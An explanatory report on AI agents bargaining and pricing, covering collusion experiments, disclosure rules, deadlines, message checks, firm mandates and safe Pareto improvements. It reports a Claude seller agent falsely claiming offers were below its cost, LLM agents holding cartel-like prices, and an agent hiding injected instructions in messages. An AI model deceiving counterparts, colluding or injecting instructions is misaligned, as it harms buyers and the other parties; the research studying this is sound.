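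There is good reason to doubt that all of this is collusion. In theory, the fear of retaliation keeps collusive prices high, but Lee's agents seldom retaliated once prices had settled. After the first 30 periods, Gemini agents cut their price in response to only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude agents to 18%. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both above the cartel price of 2.05. They then came down, except in 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, where the sellers stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition. Habit is a better explanation for this than strategy. Critics of the earlier Q-learning work argued similarly that some algorithms charged high prices because they hadn't tried enough lower ones. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word collusion, partly because of its legal meaning.

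Buyers pay the same high price either way, as Keppo and colleagues point out, but the cause affects how long that price will last. If nobody punishes price cuts, a seller with a more competitive agent can take customers from the others and keep them. In Lee's mixed markets, the agents that priced slightly below Gemini earned more than Gemini.

The evidence is mixed on whether telling agents not to collude helps. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied agents that choose how much to produce. According to Lee, prohibiting collusion in the prompt didn't reduce it in that study, but outside enforcement did.

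Evidence from real markets concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted such software, but not when only one did. This supports the idea that algorithms can weaken competition when rivals both use them, but it doesn't show that language models have done so outside simulations.

### When sellers share an intermediary

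Acting on their own, the two van dealers need repeated sales to keep prices high. They may not need them if both hand their pricing to the same service. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, study which outcomes an intermediary can sustain when every player is free to stop using it. Those outcomes depend on whether the intermediary can punish players who leave.

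Suppose the service asks $9,800 for both dealers, who each expect to earn $400. If it can't react when one dealer leaves, that dealer can ask $9,450, take the sale and earn $450. Both dealers have this incentive, so the high price doesn't last. But if the service responds by cutting the remaining dealer's price to $9,450, the dealer who leaves expects to earn only $225. Both then prefer to stay, and the price remains high even if there is only one sale. In this example, a shared intermediary adds a collusive outcome only if it can punish a dealer for leaving.

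In some markets, even a punishing intermediary can't sustain collusion. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that this happens when, after a suitable rescaling of the payoffs, each player can guarantee the competitive payoff on its own and every other outcome gives the players less in total. A fine can create these conditions. If a dealer must pay a $200 fine whenever it asks $9,800, two high-priced dealers earn only $200 each. Either can leave the service, ask $9,450 and be sure of at least $225, so the service can't keep them both.

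The theory doesn't depend on what the intermediary wants. It shows what a shared pricing service could sustain, not that any AI company coordinates its customers' prices. Two dealers who rent the same model but give it separate instructions don't have a common intermediary in this sense, because neither agent can detect when the other dealer has left or punish it for leaving.

### Many bargains, few models

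Separate negotiations could still produce cartel-like prices if the sellers' agents all behave alike. Suppose twenty dealers use the same model, and it tends to open at $10,500 and stop conceding at $9,800. A buyer who walks away from one dealer will probably face the same prices at the next, even if no dealer knows what the others are doing. Lee found such uniformity in opening prices, with every Gemini agent choosing the same one in every market, whichever models it was competing with.

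AI agents may also keep making similar choices when different ones would earn them more. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes coordination experiments in which people learned to vary their choices in such cases, but language models did not. In the paper's own simulated freight market, the agents began with an extreme consensus, and whether it lasted depended on the market's rules.

Private bargaining makes deliberate collusion harder because sellers can't punish a competitor for a discount they don't know about. If a dealer quietly gives a buyer $300 off, other dealers won't see it as they would a lower price posted online. In Keppo and colleagues' study, limiting one seller's access to price data reduced the price increase from 22% to 7%, which suggests that hiding prices from competitors matters. The protection would disappear if a single provider ran all the sellers' agents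 and used what it saw in one negotiation to set prices in another. Keppo and colleagues connect their result to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents. That case targeted information sharing between competitors.

Prices could also rise if buyers' agents share a weakness. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the same biases in buyers' agents, without any agreement between them.

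Collusion can also make impasses more common. If every dealer holds out for $9,800, a buyer who would pay $9,500 doesn't get a van, although any dealer could have sold one at that price and made a profit. In Lee's model, 1.7% of potential demand goes unserved at the competitive price, compared with 23.7% at the cartel price.

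## What should the agents be told, and how should they exchange offers?

A platform that hosts negotiations between AI agents can decide what each agent learns about the other side and how the two exchange offers, even if it doesn't control their mandates. The evidence favours letting agents revise their offers, and limiting the number of turns rather than the time. Telling each agent the other side's exact limit is riskier. It helped some agents agree when they took turns, but it prevented many worthwhile trades when each agent had to submit a single final price.

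### Revealing both limits

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with different amounts of information about the other side. They told all the agents to maximise their own gain.

In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price simultaneously. A program paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask. Agents with coarse information knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, while agents with full information knew every value and cost. The table shows the share of the possible gains that five of the models achieved.

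| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Nine of the ten models did worse with full information, and only Gemini 3.7 Flash did better. The program still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but the buyers' bids no longer reached the sellers' asking prices. Sellers run by all ten models asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers run by nine of the models bid further below their values.

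The van sale shows how this can happen. A seller who knows only that the van is worth $9,000 to them runs a greater risk of losing the sale with each dollar they add, so they might ask $9,300. A buyer who knows only their own limit might bid $9,700, and the van would sell at the midpoint, $9,500. If each learns the other's limit, the seller might ask $9,900 and the buyer might bid $9,100, since the other side would still gain at those prices. The van then wouldn't sell, because the bid is below the asking price. This is Nash's demand game, in which knowing the size of the surplus doesn't determine how the two sides divide it.

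The effect of full information also depended on the size of the surplus. When every worthwhile trade offered a large gain, full information reduced the number of completed trades for nine models. When some worthwhile trades offered only a small gain, several models completed more trades with full information, probably because knowing the exact values helped them find the narrow range of terms both sides could accept.

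The results were different when one buyer bargained with one seller. The two agents took turns sending two, four or six messages in total, and whoever sent the last one could only accept or reject. A bargaining zone always existed, which both agents knew when given coarse information. With full information, they also knew both the buyer's and the seller's limits. Full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3% with four messages, and Grok 4.7's from 80% to 100% with six.

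But the deals became much less equal. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal from 0, when one side takes everything, to 1 for an even split. GPT-5.1's average fell from 0.84 to 0.24 and Grok 4.7's from 0.89 to 0.17. In the van sale, a score of 0.84 means a $700/$300 split, and 0.24 means about $936/$64.

The side that made the first offer took most of the surplus. With two messages and full information, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the surplus when they opened and 0.4% when the buyer opened. With six messages, these shares were 74.5% and 32.6%. Several other models also reached more even deals when they had more messages, but Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7% when they opened.

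Turn-taking probably explains why greedy demands did less harm in bargaining than in the auctions. An agent that receives a greedy offer can accept it or reply, but a buyer and seller who both submit greedy sealed prices don't trade. The auctions also had more traders and a different kind of coarse information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of turn-taking. Each bargaining rate comes from only 30 negotiations, so GPT-5.1's improvement is seven extra deals.

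In a third task, agents exchanged several kinds of resources. With two kinds, disclosing exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds, nine of the ten models did better when exact values were disclosed. Disclosure therefore seems more useful for a contract with many terms than for a single price, because with many terms the agents first have to find a good deal.

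These experiments gave every agent accurate information. A real seller who knows that the platform will show their limit to the buyer has a reason to overstate it, for example by entering $9,700 instead of $9,000. The platform would then publish a price the seller has committed to, rather than their true reservation price.

### Comparing hidden prices

A neutral program can check whether the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's without showing either side the other's price. The table compares this method with haggling and full disclosure in the van sale. The single sealed prices are the equilibrium prices when each side knows only that the other's limit is between $7,000 and $12,000.

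| Procedure | What the seller learns | What the buyer learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open haggling, with the buyer now at $9,400 and the seller at $9,600 | The buyer will pay at least $9,400 | The seller will take $9,600 or less |
| One sealed price each: $9,583 asked, $9,417 bid | The bid was below $9,583 | The ask was above $9,417 |
| Hidden prices that both can revise | Whether the prices currently meet | Whether the prices currently meet |
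| Full disclosure | The buyer's limit is $10,000 | The seller's limit is $9,000 |

The two sides' single sealed prices don't meet, but if both can revise them, the buyer might go up to $9,517 and the seller down to $9,500. The program then announces a deal, and neither side has learned the other's limit.

*Experimental Evidence on Covert Bargaining Markets* (Comola and Fafchamps, 2025) tested both versions with 132 people in Paris. Groups of six could make up to ten deals per game. Each deal was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. In one of the four treatments, players submitted a single sealed price for each deal. In the other three, they could keep revising their prices and saw only whether each deal currently stood.

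When players submitted single sealed prices, they completed 27% of the profitable deals, close to the 29% that theory predicts. When they could revise their prices, they completed at least 60% in all three versions, and the share of the possible gains they captured rose from 37% to between 70% and 80%. Most players raised their bids in small steps until a deal formed. Even with revisions, they completed only about 40% of the less valuable profitable deals, compared with 80% or more of the valuable ones.

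This is good evidence for letting bargainers revise their prices, but not for hiding those prices, because players couldn't see each other's bids in any version. Comola and Fafchamps cite estimates that 17–24% of used-car negotiations and 37% of eBay negotiations failed when a profitable deal was possible. The failure rate in their own study was no lower when players could revise their prices.

Almost all the extra gains went to buyers. Buyers' final bids would have left them about 70% of what a deal was worth to them, while sellers asked for only about 33% more than their costs. The researchers suggest that people have more practice haggling as buyers than as sellers. It is unknown whether AI agents would show the same imbalance.

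The program also kept any difference between the two prices. If it had set the price at the midpoint, each player could have worked out the other's bid from their own bid and the price. But keeping the difference encourages sellers to ask for more and buyers to offer less. In the van sale, the seller would ask $9,667 instead of $9,583, and the buyer would bid $9,333 instead of $9,417. For random pairs with evenly spread limits, the share of bargaining zones that lead to a deal falls from 56% to 44%. A platform that wants more deals should set the price at the midpoint and charge a small fixed fee, if its users can tolerate revealing their final bids.

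Ending the talks earlier saved time and barely changed the results. Bargaining took 6.4 rounds on average when it continued until nobody changed a bid, and 3.9 when it stopped after a round in which no deal formed or broke.

A mediator can use private information more actively. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' resource markets, a third copy of the model proposed an exchange to maximise the total gain, and both agents privately accepted or rejected it. The mediator came close to the maximum with exact values, but with only rankings the agents did better by negotiating directly. Exact values were evidently most useful to a party that wasn't competing for a share. But the researchers gave the mediator the true values. If the van's buyer and seller had to report their own limits, both would have reason to misstate them, and the limit Myerson and Satterthwaite proved on how many deals any mediator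 can guarantee would apply again.

### Numbers or free text

Messages appear to help bargainers agree, and the largest study of this is of human bargainers. In May 2016, eBay's German site began to let desktop users attach a message of up to 250 characters to a price offer, while users of its mobile app still couldn't. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to estimate the effect of messages in 3.3 million negotiations. About 44% of the negotiations ended in a sale. Bargainers who used messages were 8 percentage points more likely to make a deal than they would have been without them, which cut their failures by 14%.

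The effect grew over the first four weeks. Sellers' messages became more alike as they gained experience, and messages that resembled those of experienced sellers were more likely to succeed. Backus and colleagues suggest that explaining a price by citing costs works well, while gushing can backfire. An AI agent could write in this style from the start.

The benefit of exchanging messages looks smaller for AI agents, perhaps because they already agree so often. In Liang and Xu's test, they nearly always agreed even without messages. Removing messages changed how four of the nine models split the surplus, but not always in the same direction.

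Free text also lets agents lie. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of $22.40 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a limit of $26.60. The buyer offered $25, and the seller replied that this was below its cost, although it had calculated a profit of $2.60 in its private explanation. The buyer raised its offer to $26. The seller again claimed this was below its cost and rejected it, so they missed a deal that would have benefited both. One case doesn't show how common such bluffs are. A numbers-only format would have prevented the false claim, but the seller could still have rejected the price.

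A reasonable compromise is to allow messages but make only a separate price field binding. Instructions hidden in a message, like those of the "Inject+Voss" agent in the MIT competition, could still influence the other agent.

### Deadlines, round limits and the cost of delay

People often settle at the last moment. In one sample of civil lawsuits, 70% settled in the final 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. A deadline can push people to concede, but a very short one can prevent a deal. When pairs of students had ten minutes to divide a salary budget, 4.5% failed to agree, compared with 31.4% of pairs given 90 seconds and 38.1% of pairs given 45 seconds. Even the rushed pairs had time for several offers, but those whose first proposals were far apart had more trouble closing the gap.

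AI agents can also fail because they don't keep track of time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract with several terms. In the timed versions, each pair had four to six minutes, and each message used up as much time as it would take to say aloud. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

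| Limit | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
| --- | --- |
| Time limit stated once at the start | 4% |
| Remaining time shown at every turn | 32% |
| Limit of five to nine turns | 98–100% |

The clock had little effect on the quality of offers, but it increased the odds that an agent would accept one more than sixfold. Without it, agents kept bargaining over good offers until time ran out.

Reminding agents at each turn that the deadline was approaching worked even better than telling them the exact number of seconds left. Repeating the original time limit helped much less. Telling agents to estimate the remaining time raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 1.7% to 35.7% but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's, so a platform would need to test this with each model. GPT-4.1 agreed in 45% of negotiations without a clock and 72% with one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal in time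 either way. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may keep better track of time.

The simulated speaking time caused much of the difficulty. When Sehgal and colleagues removed it, GPT-5.1 always reached a deal if it had at least two minutes, with or without a clock. Deadlines are therefore most likely to cause impasses in voice calls, such as the freight negotiations described earlier, or when a model reasons for a long time before each reply.

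A limit on turns avoids the problem of tracking time, but it can favour whoever makes the last offer, because the other side must accept it or get nothing. With full information and six messages, GPT-5.1 made the last possible offer in 17 of Erdogan and colleagues' 30 negotiations, and in 13 of those it demanded more than in its previous proposal. Making the end unpredictable can weaken this advantage. Comola and Fafchamps ended long games at random between the sixth and eighth rounds to discourage last-minute bidding, though they didn't compare this with a fixed end.

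A turn limit can also cut off agents who have nearly agreed, as it often did in AgenticPay. A platform could prevent this by splitting any remaining difference of less than, say, $10 when the turns run out. Each side would then give up less than $5 from its last offer.

Making delay costly speeds up the talks. When Liang and Xu removed the cost of delay from their agents' prompts, negotiations lengthened from an average of 3.39 rounds to 4.02, but the agents captured about the same share of the surplus before discounting. Unequal costs of delay also favour the more patient side, as in their main test. Liang and Xu recommend that firms cap the number of rounds, refer stalled negotiations to someone else and use final offers for urgent contracts, but didn't test these measures.

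### Checking the agents' messages

Two standards already help agents from different companies work together. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find each other, delegate tasks and negotiate. Both govern how messages travel, but neither ensures that a negotiation leads to a sensible result.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose adding bargaining rules to A2A. Every message must be an offer, an acceptance or a rejection. Offers must follow in order, an acceptance must identify the offer it accepts, and neither side can move the deadline. A program between the agents sends back any message that breaks these rules. It delivers other suspicious messages, such as an offer worse for the sender than its last one, with a warning.

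The test used two small Llama models from Meta. Two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. Each agent valued one good twice as highly as the other good, and the two agents preferred different goods. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces the largest total gain, while splitting both goods evenly produces 75% of that gain. Each cell in the table covers 30 negotiations.

| | Free conversation | Fixed message types | Fixed types plus checking |
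| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B: deals | 90% (about 97% after review) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout: deals | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: share of possible gain, if a deal | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout: share of possible gain, if a deal | 76% | 84% | 83% |

The fixed format prevented at most a few failures. Two of Llama 3.1's three apparent impasses in free conversation were agreements that the scoring software missed because the agents didn't word their acceptance as expected. Software that carries out real contracts could make the same mistake, so an unambiguous acceptance message is still useful. Checking didn't raise the agreement rate further, but it made the results more consistent, especially for the smaller model. Most deals were still far from the best one, since the rules don't help agents discover what the other side values.

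In a harder task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and only 1 of 24 attempts succeeded. Albayaydh and Zhao blame both the task and a flaw in their set-up, so this result isn't evidence against the format.

They also ran auctions in which the highest of three bidders wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy under this rule. The bidder with the highest value won every time with both models, but Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value in all 30 auctions and Llama 3.1 in only one. So an agent may not bid honestly even when honesty is the best strategy.

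The same principle is expensive to apply to a sale between two parties. For honesty to be the best strategy for both, the van's buyer would pay the seller's reported limit, $9,000, and the seller would receive the buyer's, $10,000, with someone else supplying the $1,000 difference. Neither could then improve its own price by misreporting its limit.

The message rules also don't check whether a deal is worth making. Erdogan and colleagues added such a check to their bargaining experiment, and it blocked 13 attempts by Claude Sonnet 5 to accept a loss. In 11 of them, the agent had recommended rejecting the offer in its own written explanation. In one case, a buyer with a limit of $41.40 tried to accept $55 from a seller with a cost of $35. The check prevented the loss, but the buyer had used the final message, so the negotiation ended in an impasse even though a bargaining zone existed. A platform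 that adds such a check should also give the agents another turn when it blocks a deal.

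## How can firm mandates be kept from blocking agreement?

The van's buyer and seller would both accept any price between $9,000 and $10,000. But if the seller's agent must refuse anything below $9,700 and the buyer's agent can't go above $9,300, the agents can't reach a deal, even on a well-designed platform. Someone has to loosen a mandate, or the principals have to decide beforehand what happens when their mandates conflict.

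### Giving the agent the true limit

The simplest remedy is to let the agent go as far as its principal's reservation price. Either side can do this alone. If the seller lowers its agent's floor to its reservation price of $9,000 and the buyer's ceiling stays at $9,300, the van can sell, and the seller gains up to $300 instead of nothing. The benchmarks in which agents nearly always agreed all set the agents' limits at their principals' true reservation prices.

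The agent may reveal the limit or stop bargaining once offers reach it, as some agents appeared to do in the tests on retail products. A seller can reduce this risk by putting only the target of $9,700 in the prompt and keeping the true limit in ordinary code outside the model. If the talks are about to fail, the code accepts any offer above $9,000. The model can't reveal a limit that isn't in its prompt, but a buyer who learns that sellers' agents work this way can wait for the last round.

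### Asking the principal before walking away

Another option is to keep the floor but have the agent report back to its principal before it gives up. Reid and colleagues note that the software around a language model can include approval checkpoints, where the agent stops until a person decides. Suppose the seller's agent is stuck at $9,700 for the van and the buyer's at $9,300, and each principal may revise the limit once. The seller hoped to gain $700 but must now choose between $300 and nothing. The van sells at $9,300 if only the seller gives way, and they can meet at $9,500 if both do.

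A revision stage works well as long as nobody expects it. Each principal would still prefer the other to give way, so the stage has the same payoffs as the game between hard and soft bargainers, and 16% of clashes still end in impasse. But each side now gets $420 on average from a clash instead of nothing. A soft bargainer gets only $300 from a hard one, so everybody who expects a revision stage starts hard.

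| | No revision | Revision comes as a surprise | Both expect it after half of clashes | Both expect it after every clash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that each side starts hard | 40% | 40% | 69% | 100% |
| Negotiations that clash | 16% | 16% | 48% | 100% |
| Negotiations that fail | 16% | 3% | 28% | 16% |
| Each side's average gain | $420 | $487 | $362 | $420 |

In this game, letting principals revise their mandates saves no deals overall if everyone expects it, and an unreliable right of revision is worse than none. But this calculation assumes that principals set hard mandates to exploit each other. Revision should help more when a floor is too high for another reason, such as a poor guess about the market or a fairness rule the principal wrote before seeing any offers. A floor the other side can't see rarely wins a better price, so a principal loses little by making it revisable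 without telling the other side.

Sending principals too many reports of impasses would defeat the purpose of delegating. At the rates in the Yale tournament, 1,000 negotiations would produce about 370 impasses, and only about 40 of those would have had a bargaining zone. A program could forward only the impasses in which the other side's last offer beat the principal's true limit.

The other side also has to wait for the answer. Reid and colleagues stress that an organisation can control only its own agents, so the seller can pause its agent but can't stop the buyer's agent from buying another van in the meantime. A marketplace whose rules bind both sides could keep the last offers open for an hour.

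### Making a clash harmless

The principals can also agree in advance on what will happen if their mandates clash. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for "safe Pareto improvements", which are joint changes to delegates' instructions that leave every principal at least as well off as under the original instructions, however the delegates would have played. Principals can accept such a change without estimating how likely each outcome is or agreeing on who deserves what.

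In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each sends a delegate, who can demand the desert or give it up, and can bring an army or leave it at home. A country with an army can invade one without, so both delegates bring armies, and if both demand the desert, there is a war. The two parliaments can improve on this by telling their delegates to leave the armies at home but, if both demand the desert, to treat that outcome as if it were a war. Each cell in the table gives Aliceland's payoff and then Bobbesia's.

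| Delegates' choices | Default, with armies | Score the delegates play for, without armies | What the countries really get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. In the symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time. The one meeting in 16 that would have led to war now leads to a harmless dispute, which raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

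The false score is necessary because delegates who knew that an unarmed clash was worth 1 to their countries would always demand the desert, which would be the better choice whatever the other delegate did. A country whose delegate would otherwise have won the desert would then get 1 instead of 2, so the change wouldn't be safe. Each instruction must also depend on the other country giving the matching one, or one country could send an army against an unarmed opponent.

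In the van sale, both principals could tell their agents to bargain as if a clash meant no sale, but agree that the van will sell for $9,500 if the agents do clash. The 16% of negotiations that used to fail would then give each side $500, raising the average gain from $420 to $500. A seller who is confident that the buyer's agent will give way expects to gain $700 and would refuse a fixed price of $9,500. That seller can accept this arrangement because it still gives them $700 if the buyer's agent gives way.

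Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that delegates never choose an option that is worse than some other option no matter what the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that delegates play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is doubtful for language models, which can react to small changes in the wording of a prompt. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that names can matter to people too.

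### Can an AI agent follow such an instruction?

An agent that knows the van will sell at $9,500 after a clash has to bargain as if it wouldn't. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar pretence. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that threats against it do no real damage. In one of the paper's 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The agent should give in to both threats equally often, but its principal loses nothing if it refuses the second.

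Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked best, and a method with three separate prompts came close. The first prompt has the model detect a surrogate threat, the second has it rewrite that threat as the ordinary threat, and the third asks for a response without showing the surrogate version. The prompts are separate because a model that knows a threat is harmless might be less inclined to give in.

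The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues checked whether the agents had become too keen to keep money from burning when nobody was making a threat. The three-prompt method changed their choices by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are all old now, and they did not bargain with a second agent. The experiment shows that a model can follow such an instruction, which is easier than convincing the other side that it will.

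*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) tries to avoid that second problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that proving what a delegate is really trying to achieve takes a great deal of transparency, so they prefer promises that others can check afterwards. In their "token game", the players first promise which real actions will follow from each combination of labels, then choose the labels, which have no consequences of their own. Nobody has to pretend, because the players bargain over what they will really get.

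This honesty limits what a token game can do. In the van game, three of the four outcomes already use the whole $1,000, so improving any of them for one side would make it worse for the other. Improving only the fourth outcome, the impasse, would change each side's incentive to bargain hard.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) proposes a way to let a sale go through when mandates clash, without changing how the two sides bargain. Suppose the buyer and seller promise that after a clash the van will still be sold, but the whole $1,000 gain will go to an investor. A clash is then as bad for them as before, so they have no reason to bargain differently. An investor who expects 16% of negotiations to clash would pay up to $160 for this promise. If the two sides receive the full $160 and split it equally, whether or not a clash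 occurs, each side's average gain rises from $420 to $500. The investor must have no influence over the bargaining, and the principals must make no other commitments before they sell the promise.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several kinds of safe improvement on randomly generated games. Letting the players pay each other made improvements more common and larger, but also made it harder for them to agree on which one to use.

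### Objections to safe improvements

The principals still have to choose a fallback, and they would disagree about which price is best. A sale at $9,400 or $9,600 after a clash would be just as safe as one at $9,500. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a principal can accept whatever the other side proposes, since even a fallback of $9,900 leaves the buyer $100 better off than an impasse. This holds for a single sale, but if a buyer becomes known for accepting any fallback, sellers will often propose $9,900.

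*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines whether self-interested principals would choose to take part. In its model, as in Tennenholtz's, each side submits a program that can read the other's. If the programs' default choices clash, they switch to a better outcome if both name the same one. In one example, two AI assistants each insist on their own principal's favourite time for a meeting, so the principals don't meet. Assistants that could renegotiate would settle on a third time that is neither principal's favourite.

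DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, if principals don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate, each prefers a program that guarantees it at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. This guarantee is valuable for the meeting, where it is 1 instead of 0. For the van it can be worthless, because a sale at $9,000 is efficient and gives the seller nothing. If custom limited prices to between $9,300 and $9,700, each side's guarantee would be $300.

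A more serious worry is that making clashes less harmful encourages bigger demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, treats this as an open problem. If a clash leads to a sale at $9,500, the seller does better by always sending a hard agent. That agent will also meet buyers who haven't joined the arrangement. If 40% of those buyers are hard, 40% of its negotiations with them fail, compared with 16% before. One remedy the center discusses is to take part only with principals whose demands don't depend on whether the other side takes part, but it is difficult to check what they would have demanded otherwise.

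All these calculations also assume that the payoffs are known. If the most a buyer would pay is $9,400, a fallback price of $9,500 leaves the buyer worse off than no sale. The buyer therefore needs a right to refuse, but a buyer who would pay more can use the same right to pretend that $9,500 is too high.

### Commitments that take effect only together

Schelling's letter writers committed themselves to incompatible demands because each promise took effect immediately. This can't happen if a commitment takes effect only when the other side commits too.

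*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) builds this rule into a three-stage game. Each agent proposes its own next action. After seeing both proposals, each decides whether to commit to the combined plan. If both commit, they must carry it out; otherwise, each is free to act as it likes.

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. If only one player promises to cooperate, the other does better by defecting. Under the three-stage rule, if both propose to cooperate and then both commit, each gets 3. If either declines to commit, they play the ordinary game, where both defect and get 2. Zhu and colleagues proved that this rule makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium is better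 for both players. They also used reinforcement learning to train agents to propose and commit on their own. In several social dilemmas, these agents earned more than agents that learned independently, paid each other under contracts or had a mediator.

A prisoner's dilemma has only one way to cooperate, but the van's buyer and seller have many possible prices and disagree about them. If the seller proposes $9,700 and the buyer proposes $9,300, neither proposal takes effect and the talks can continue. The rule keeps the two sides from locking themselves into an impasse, but they still have to agree on a price.

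A bargainer can also commit to pay for a particular response. In the van sale, delivery would cost the seller $50 and is worth $300 to the buyer. The buyer can secure delivery with a binding promise to pay slightly more than $50 for it, and gains almost $250. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, studied how hard it is to find the best such promise. It is easy when there are two parties who know each other's preferences. A program calculates the smallest payment that would make the other side go along with each outcome, then picks the most profitable outcome. The problem is NP-hard in general if several parties respond at once or the other side's preferences are private, so no known method stays fast as the number of options grows. This could matter for a supply contract with dozens of terms, though it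 hardly matters for a single van.

### Mediators and arbitrators

Two principals who are considering revising their limits would each like the other to go first. A mediator can remove that problem by proposing $9,500 to both and announcing a deal only if both accept. If the proposal fails, the buyer doesn't learn that a seller who accepted was willing to go below $9,700. The proposal has to reach the principals, or agents with wider mandates, because the original agents would have to reject it.

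A mediator who will make only one proposal has some leverage, because a seller who rejects $9,500 gives up $500 and gets nothing in return. If the seller expects a second proposal, the seller may do better by rejecting the first. Zhu and colleagues warn that mediators who aim for the best joint result may become ineffective when that result conflicts strongly with the parties' own interests.

An arbitrator can impose a price if both principals have agreed to this in advance. But an arbitrator who tends to split the difference gives both sides a reason not to concede, because every $100 the seller adds to the final demand raises the price by $50. In final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses for some salaries, the arbitrator must choose one side's offer unchanged, so an extreme offer is more likely to lose.

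Concessions are still risky. Suppose the arbitrator picks whichever offer is closer to a fair price, and both sides think this price is equally likely to be anywhere from $9,250 to $9,750. A more extreme offer gets a side a better price if it wins but makes it less likely to win. These effects balance when the seller asks $9,750 and the buyer offers $9,250. Agents stuck at $9,700 and $9,300 would therefore move further apart before the decision. If they instead thought the range was $9,400 to $9,600, the seller would ask $9,600 and the buyer would offer $9,400, so a more predictable arbitrator brings the two sides closer.

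Arbitration can also replace agreements that the parties would have reached alone. Suppose the seller expects the arbitrator to award $9,600, the buyer expects $9,400, and arbitration costs each of them $50. The seller won't settle for less than $9,550, and the buyer won't pay more than $9,450. If arbitration cost each of them $150, they could settle anywhere between $9,450 and $9,550. A platform that offers free arbitration is therefore likely to see it used often.

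### When an agent's signature binds its principal

If the seller's agent sells the van for $9,300, below its price floor, there is no impasse, but the seller may try to cancel the sale. *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen, 2004) lists six grounds on which the common law can hold a principal to a contract that a human agent made.

| Ground | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Express authority | The seller told the agent to accept $9,300 |
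| Implied authority | The seller hired the agent to sell the van, and arranging the handover is a normal part of that job |
| Apparent authority | The seller told the buyer that the agent could settle the price, but privately set a floor of $9,700 |
| Estoppel | The seller watched the agent agree to $9,300 and didn't object |
| Ratification | The seller approved the sale afterwards |
| Inherent agency power | The buyer thought the agent owned the van, and agents in that position usually make such sales |

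Inherent agency power can bind a principal to a deal it had forbidden its agent to make. In *Watteau v. Fenwick* (1892), brewers who owned a beer-house had forbidden its manager to buy anything except bottled ales and mineral waters. He bought cigars on credit from a supplier who thought the business was his, and the court made the brewers pay for them.

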